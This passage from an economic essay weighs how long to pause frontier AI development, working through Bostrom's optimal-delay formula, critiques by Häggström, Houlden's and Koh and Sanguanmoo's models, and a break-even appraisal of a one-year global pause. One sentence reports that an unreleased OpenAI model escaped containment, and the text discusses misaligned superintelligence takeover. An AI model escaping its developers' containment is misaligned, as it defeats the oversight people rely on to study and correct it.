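Launching now or never are not the only options, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

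For example, suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. It also gives each person a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, which matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the launch would have succeeded. That loss is also about 2 points, so the best delay is only eight months.

The table shows the best delay for other starting risks. The second column is a calculation from the formula.

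| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

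The 31.4 years also comes from the formula. Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for that case, the same as for a starting risk of 80 percent, which seems to be an error.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favor launching early. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further delay gains little. If it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk hardly changes. The longest delays make sense when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still reduces the risk meaningfully. At Gan's fitted productivity, the risk falls by almost two-thirds a year, so for a starting risk of 25 percent, the best delay is a little over two years.

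### What changes the answer

The next table shows how the best delay depends on what people value. The last row is a calculation from Bostrom's formula.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 3% rate, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
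| The same, with some aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |
| No discounting, but only 20 extra years of life | 10.8 years | 19.5 years | 74 years |

Discounting favors waiting because most of the extra life is far in the future. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch therefore multiplies the value of the future by less than 2, compared with 35 without discounting.

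A better quality of life after launch favors going sooner. If life would improve enough, discounting also favors an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. But with a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by a tenth each year, it is best to wait while the risk is above 34 percent, no matter how good life would become, because launching sooner would put that better life at too much risk.

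People with the risk aversion in the fourth row would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom bases the strength of this risk aversion on studies of how people value additional years of life, and including it makes only a modest difference.

The last row, which matters most for an actual appraisal, assumes 20 extra years of life instead of more than a thousand. The best delay then rises from eight months to almost 11 years in the first case, and from zero to 74 years in the third. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring good but ordinary medicine should therefore not use Bostrom's short delays.

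Other medical progress could also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom estimates that if treatments were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Some critics think he should have put a probability on such progress in his main analysis instead of treating it as a separate scenario. This criticism is reasonable, since most AI-designed drugs already come from narrow tools.

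People of different ages would also choose different delays. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best delay of zero for someone with ten years left to live and four years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would shorten the best delay further, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

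### Future generations and consent

Bostrom counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this an odd choice for a philosopher whose earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who could live in the future. Häggström also thinks Bostrom's model leaves out what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in return for living to age 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

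Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis sets future generations aside and does not by itself support any policy. Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. In answer to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that counting only existing people is not his overall view but could be part of a more plausible one. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now.

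That is true of government budgets, but caring even a little about later generations changes the result a lot. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. The best delay for people alive today is then about nine years, which leaves a risk of 19 percent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, which would cut the risk to 6 percent.

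Häggström's demand for consent is about who may decide, so it doesn't change the calculation. It is also a problem for a delay, since people who are old or ill may not agree to wait either.

### Reaching the capability first

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have an AI that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress then slows as they solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 percent a year at first, then 25 percent, then 5 or 10 percent, and finally 2 percent.

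Suppose, with invented lengths, that the first stage lasts six months and the second a year. A starting risk of 20 percent falls to 11 percent after the first stage and to 8 percent after the second. If progress then slows to 5 percent a year, launching is best under the simple formula at any risk below 32 percent. The best pause therefore lasts 18 months. In Bostrom's own results, which include discounting and risk aversion, the best pause at this point is also usually months or a few years.

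He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier work is worthwhile because it brings forward the period of fast safety progress. By this reasoning, a cap on training that begins years before superintelligence delays the benefits at a time when waiting achieves relatively little.

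There are two reasons to be careful with this advice. In Gan's model, a pause usually works best at the start, because early safety knowledge protects against every later model. And Bostrom's plan assumes that developers can safely contain a finished model while they study it, but an unreleased OpenAI model has already escaped.

### When a pause goes wrong

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could fail that these formulas leave out. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when they need it. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or catch up dangerously fast when the pause ends. Enforcement may require so much surveillance and control that it makes governments more authoritarian.

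Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but may exempt the military. A well-enforced global ban could cover the military too, but it is more likely to become permanent, since no other country could continue the work. A temporary ban could also continue indefinitely without a formal decision if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting. He sees fewer of these dangers in a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

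A small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh its benefit. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the risk from 10 to 6 percent. In Bostrom's basic model, that raises life expectancy by about 24 years, after subtracting the years lost by waiting. A 2 percent chance that the pause becomes a permanent ban would cancel that gain. This chance would matter much less if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

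### Adding income

Bostrom's model has no economic growth, but he cites Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's first model, in which people use AI for some years and then stop. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when AI is not in use, which makes AI less necessary. With γ close to 1, growth of 10 percent with AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the recommended period of use falls from 37 years to 15.

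In Houlden's model, people can also pause before they start using AI, and the yearly risk falls while they wait. In the first published results, the best choice for the higher values of γ was not to pause. According to a correction from August 2025, the program had found local rather than global optima, and with the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some of those cases.

The model's equations determine the length of these pauses. Suppose AI raises growth to 30 percent, its yearly risk starts at 1 percent and falls by about a tenth each year, and γ is 2.

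| Discount rate | Best pause | Use of AI afterwards | Gain in total welfare from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 14 years | About 6 years | About 1% |
| 4% | About 5½ years | About 5 years | About 0.2% |

The gains are small because γ = 2 limits how much growth can add to welfare, and because people would use AI for only about three years even without a pause. The model also assumes that people can turn AI off and keep all the income it has brought them. That may be impossible once an economy depends on AI.

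### Learning before it is too late

A delay can also be useful because it gives people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. People learn by waiting if evidence arrives over time without wider use of the technology, as in *Regulating transformative technologies* by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024). They learn by doing if they have to use the technology to discover its harms, as in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* by Joshua Gans (2025).

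In an invented example, suppose a technology has a benefit of 100 if it is safe but does 200 of damage if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 20 percent. Adopting it fully now has an expected value of 40. If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 95 but reveals whether the technology is harmful, people can adopt it only if it is safe, and the expected value rises to 76. This is the case for slow adoption when harm is irreversible. If people could undo most of the harm, so that the damage was only 10, adopting now would be worth 78, which is more than the value of waiting.

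If people learn only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting a year and only postpone the benefit. Using it at a tenth of full scale for a year risks damage of only 20, and if this is enough to reveal whether the technology is safe, the expected value is about 72. When learning depends on use, increasing use slowly is therefore better than halting it completely.

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in a model of a regulator and an AI company. The company is too willing to take risks, because it may bear only part of the harm or receive an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator, and expanding the technology is irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the company may expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it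 would stop expanding if it controlled the technology directly.

The cap works even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned. If a company that likes risk still chooses to go slower than the cap, it must have a reason to be careful, and the public, which is more cautious, benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives the best worst-case result across all the preferences and ways of learning they consider. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

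In their model, going slowly is better when dangers become apparent with time alone, or when it gives people time to develop protections that are harder to add once the technology is widely used. They don't estimate how strict the cap should be, and because the model includes only one company, it doesn't cover a rival country that ignores the limit. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause now seemed premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a lot.

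Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan in that model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it fails. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5 percent or a 50 percent risk. If it passes three tests in a row, the chance that it carries the higher risk drops from 50 to 13 percent, ignoring any safety progress between tests.

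Decision-makers could apply the same principle to a global limit by specifying which test results would end or extend it, instead of fixing its length in advance. As Bostrom points out, the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

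## A worked appraisal of a one-year global pause

Suppose every country stops frontier training for a year, keeps using existing models, and then lets development resume where it stopped. People would adopt the same transformative AI a year from now instead of today, after another year of safety research. How much would that research have to lower the probability of extinction to offset the benefits lost to the delay?

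The calculation covers the whole world and counts lost income as lost consumption, so it leaves out transfers and the fall in the value of data centers. The inputs come from Jones, Bostrom and Gan, but the break-even figures below are new calculations.

### Deriving the break-even

Let *A* be the value of the future if people adopt AI now and survive. Let *W* be the value of the year of waiting, and *L* the value of everything after that year if people then adopt AI and survive. If the risk of extinction is *p* now and *p* − *x* a year later, waiting pays when

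*W* + (1 − *p* + *x*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*A*.

The break-even risk reduction is therefore

*x* = [(1 − *p*)(*A* − *L*) − *W*]/*L*.

When *p* is very small, this is close to (*A* − *W* − *L*)/*L*, the value lost by waiting divided by the value still to come.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent with AI and 2 percent without it, a year of life worth six years of consumption, and an effective discount rate of 2 percent.

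**Growth only, γ = 2.** A year of life has utility 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* starts at 1.

- *A* = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7
- *W* = 5.95, slightly under 6 because of discounting
- *L* = exp(−0.02) × 7/0.02 − exp(−0.04)/0.12 = 335.1
- Waiting loses 0.65, so the break-even is 0.65/335.1, or about 0.2 percentage points.

**Growth only, γ = 1.** Utility is 6 + ln *c*.

- *A* = 6/0.02 + 0.10/0.02² = 550
- *W* = 5.95
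- *L* = exp(−0.02) × 551 = 540.1, where the extra 1 comes from the 2 percent growth during the wait
- Waiting loses 3.96, so the break-even is about 0.7 points.

**Growth and half as many deaths, γ = 2.** The effective discount rate falls to 1.5 percent once people adopt AI.

- *A* = 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0
- *W* = 5.95
- *L* = exp(−0.02) × 7/0.015 − exp(−0.04)/0.115 = 449.1
- Waiting loses 2.95, so the break-even is about 0.65 points.

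**Bostrom's life expectancies.** Bostrom's basic model compares 40 remaining years with 1,400, without discounting or income.

- *A* = 1,400
- *W* = 0.99, because a few people die during the year
- *L* = exp(−0.025) × 1,400 = 1,365.4
- Waiting loses 33.6 years, so the break-even is about 2.4 to 2.5 points.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answers. A year's delay loses a share of the future's value equal to the fall in the yearly death rate that AI would have brought, plus the loss from having 8 percent less consumption from then on. For γ = 2, the consumption loss is 0.08/0.12 = 0.67, or 0.2 percent of 341.7. For γ = 1, it is 0.08/0.02 = 4, or 0.7 percent of 550. When AI also halves deaths, the death rate falls by 0.5 percentage points and consumption adds 0.15, for a total loss of 0.65 percent. In Bostrom's model, the death rate falls by 2.43 percentage points, from 2.5 to 0.07 percent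 a year.

The shortcut also shows why Bostrom's figure is so much higher. He starts from a higher death rate than Jones and assumes that superintelligence removes almost all of it. Discounting explains little of the gap, because at a 3 percent discount rate his break-even would still be about 2.5 points when the starting risk is very low.

### Comparing the break-even with what a year buys

The first five rows of the table show the reduction each valuation requires, in percentage points. The row with 20 extra years uses Bostrom's more modest case, in which life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years. The last two rows show what a year of delay might achieve at Gan's fitted safety productivity and at half of it.

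| | Starting risk 75% | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed: growth only, γ = 2 | None | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Needed: growth only, γ = 1 | None | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Needed: growth and half as many deaths, γ = 2 | None | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Needed: Bostrom, 20 extra years | None | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Needed: Bostrom, 1,400 years | 0.56 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| A year buys, fitted productivity | 36 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
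| A year buys, half productivity | 19 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The required reduction shrinks as the starting risk rises, because people are certain to benefit from the year of waiting but lose the benefits of AI only if adopting it would have gone well. "None" means that waiting is worthwhile even if safety research achieves nothing, since people at least live another year before adopting AI, which would probably go badly.

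At 75 percent, every valuation favors the pause by a wide margin. Under Jones's valuation, though, one year would not be enough, because it leaves a risk of 39 percent, which is still above his cutoffs for adopting AI at all.

At 5 percent, the pause is worthwhile under every valuation if safety research is as productive as Gan's fit implies. If it is half as productive, the year yields 2.0 points, which is enough for all of Jones's versions but not for someone who expects 1,400 years of life.

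At a 1 percent risk, the decision depends most on the valuation. Someone who expects only faster growth and uses γ = 2 should accept the pause at either productivity. Someone who expects 1,400 years of life should reject it, because it could reduce the risk by at most 1 percentage point. With γ = 1, the pause loses slightly more than it gains. With half as many deaths, its gains and losses are equal at the fitted productivity, and the small risk from AI already in use during the pause would be enough to make the pause not worthwhile.

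An appraiser who distrusts Gan's figures can instead calculate what share of the risk the one-year pause must remove to be worthwhile. If the initial risk is 5 percent, the pause must remove 2 percent of that risk in Jones's growth-only version with γ = 2, 11 to 13 percent in Jones's other two versions, and 47 percent with Bostrom's 1,400 years. The first three requirements are modest. If the initial risk is 1 percent, the pause must remove 18 to 71 percent of it in Jones's versions.

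These results could change depending on how laboratories use the freed chips. In Gan's model, a pause in which all compute serves customers produces safety knowledge at half the usual rate, so the last row of the table also describes that pause at the fitted productivity. Moving the freed research compute to safety work instead more than doubles the usual rate. By Gan's formulas, the year-long pause would then lower risk by about 4.5 percentage points from a starting risk of 5 percent and by 0.9 points from 1 percent. That would be enough for every valuation at 1 percent except Bostrom's 1,400 years.

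### How the inputs change the break-even

Jones's growth rate is much higher than most economists expect. If AI raised growth to only 3.5 percent, the break-even for γ = 2 would fall from 0.2 to about 0.08 points. If AI prevented 5 percent of deaths instead of half, the break-even of 0.65 points would fall to about 0.24. If AI halved deaths but took 20 years, the break-even would be about 0.5 points, which would break the tie at 1 percent in favor of the pause.

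A lower value of life has the opposite effect. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, the break-even for the growth-only case with γ = 2 would rise to about 0.35 points.

It would be a mistake to combine the smallest benefits with the highest starting risk, since weaker AI would probably also be less dangerous.

### What the calculation leaves out

| Omission | Effect on the cost of waiting | Effect on the harm prevented | Case for the pause |
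|---|---|---|---|
| Financial disruption | Higher | Little | Weaker |
| Enforcement costs | Higher | Little | Weaker |
| Evasion | Little | Lower | Weaker |
| Benefits from existing AI | Lower | Little | Stronger |
| Catch-up growth | Lower | Lower | Stronger at low risk |
| Catastrophes short of extinction | Little | Higher or lower | Depends on the catastrophe |
| Future generations | Usually lower, relative to the future at stake | Higher | Usually stronger |
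| A pause that lasts longer than planned | Higher | Higher, but by less each year | Usually weaker |

The direct cost of financial disruption would raise the break-even only slightly. The earlier estimate put the loss from a crash in AI shares at about 1.4 percent of a year's GDP. If consumption fell by that much for a year, the break-even for γ = 2 would rise by 0.004 points, because the future at stake is worth more than 300 times a year's consumption. A 10 percent fall would add 0.03 points. Bostrom worries that a recession could also make people pessimistic and more inclined to fight over what they have, an effect that is harder to quantify.

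The direct cost of enforcement is also small. A cost of $100 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of world output. But effective enforcement might have to cover much more than the largest training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that moves all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and tracks the production of new chips, while still permitting the use of existing models. Because data and algorithms would keep improving under a limit on compute alone, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check limits on research too. The more intrusive these checks become, the more weight an appraiser should give to Bostrom's warning about authoritarian control.

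Evasion reduces the benefit of a one-year pause. Gan assumes that laboratories follow the rules, and concedes that regulators would find it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research than training from inference. If secret or mislabeled work canceled half of the benefit, the pause would lower risk by 1.6 percentage points from a starting risk of 5 percent, and by 0.3 points from 1 percent. At a starting risk of 1 percent, the pause would then be worthwhile only in the growth-only version with γ = 2.

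Jones's 2 percent growth figure excludes any benefits from AI during the pause, so counting the benefits of existing AI lowers the estimated cost. If wider use of existing models raised growth to 3 percent that year, the part of the break-even that comes from lost growth would fall by an eighth.

Catch-up after the pause would lower both its cost and its benefit. If the benefits of AI arrived only 5.2 months late, like the final capability level in Gan's scenario, and safety research gained only that much time, the pause would cut a starting risk of 1 percent by 0.36 percentage points. The break-even reduction would fall to about 0.3 points for γ = 1 and slightly less for half as many deaths, so both versions would favor the pause. This is because the first months of safety research remove the most risk, while each month of delay costs about the same.

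The comparison also counts every AI takeover as extinction, but Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If half of such takeovers left people alive and no worse off, the pause would prevent only half as much harm. But the calculation omits disasters that kill many people without ending humanity, and preventing those would add to the benefit.

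Bostrom leaves out future generations, while Jones includes them at a discount. If the effective discount rate without AI were 0.55 percent instead of 2 percent, the break-even in the growth-only case with γ = 2 would fall from 0.2 to 0.06 points. In the case with half as many deaths, Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a year's delay leaves the population 0.5 percent smaller at every later date. The break-even therefore never falls below 0.5 points, however low the discount rate. If the number of births each year were fixed instead, the population would level off and this minimum would disappear.

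A pause that overruns could reverse the result. At the fitted productivity, one year of delay lowers a starting risk of 5 percent to 1.8 percent, and a second year lowers it only to 0.65 percent. With 1,400 years of life at stake, a one-year delay must cut the risk by 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, and it cuts it by 3.2. A two-year delay must cut the risk by 4.7 points but cuts it by only 4.4.

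The possibility that a pause never ends matters even more. When the starting risk is low, each 1 percent chance of a permanent ban adds about a hundredth of the cutoff for adopting AI now or never. That is 0.05 percentage points for growth only with γ = 2, about 0.3 with half as many deaths, 0.36 for γ = 1, and almost 1 for Bostrom's 1,400 years. In the last case, a 1 percent chance of a permanent ban would cancel the whole net benefit of a one-year pause from a starting risk of 5 percent.
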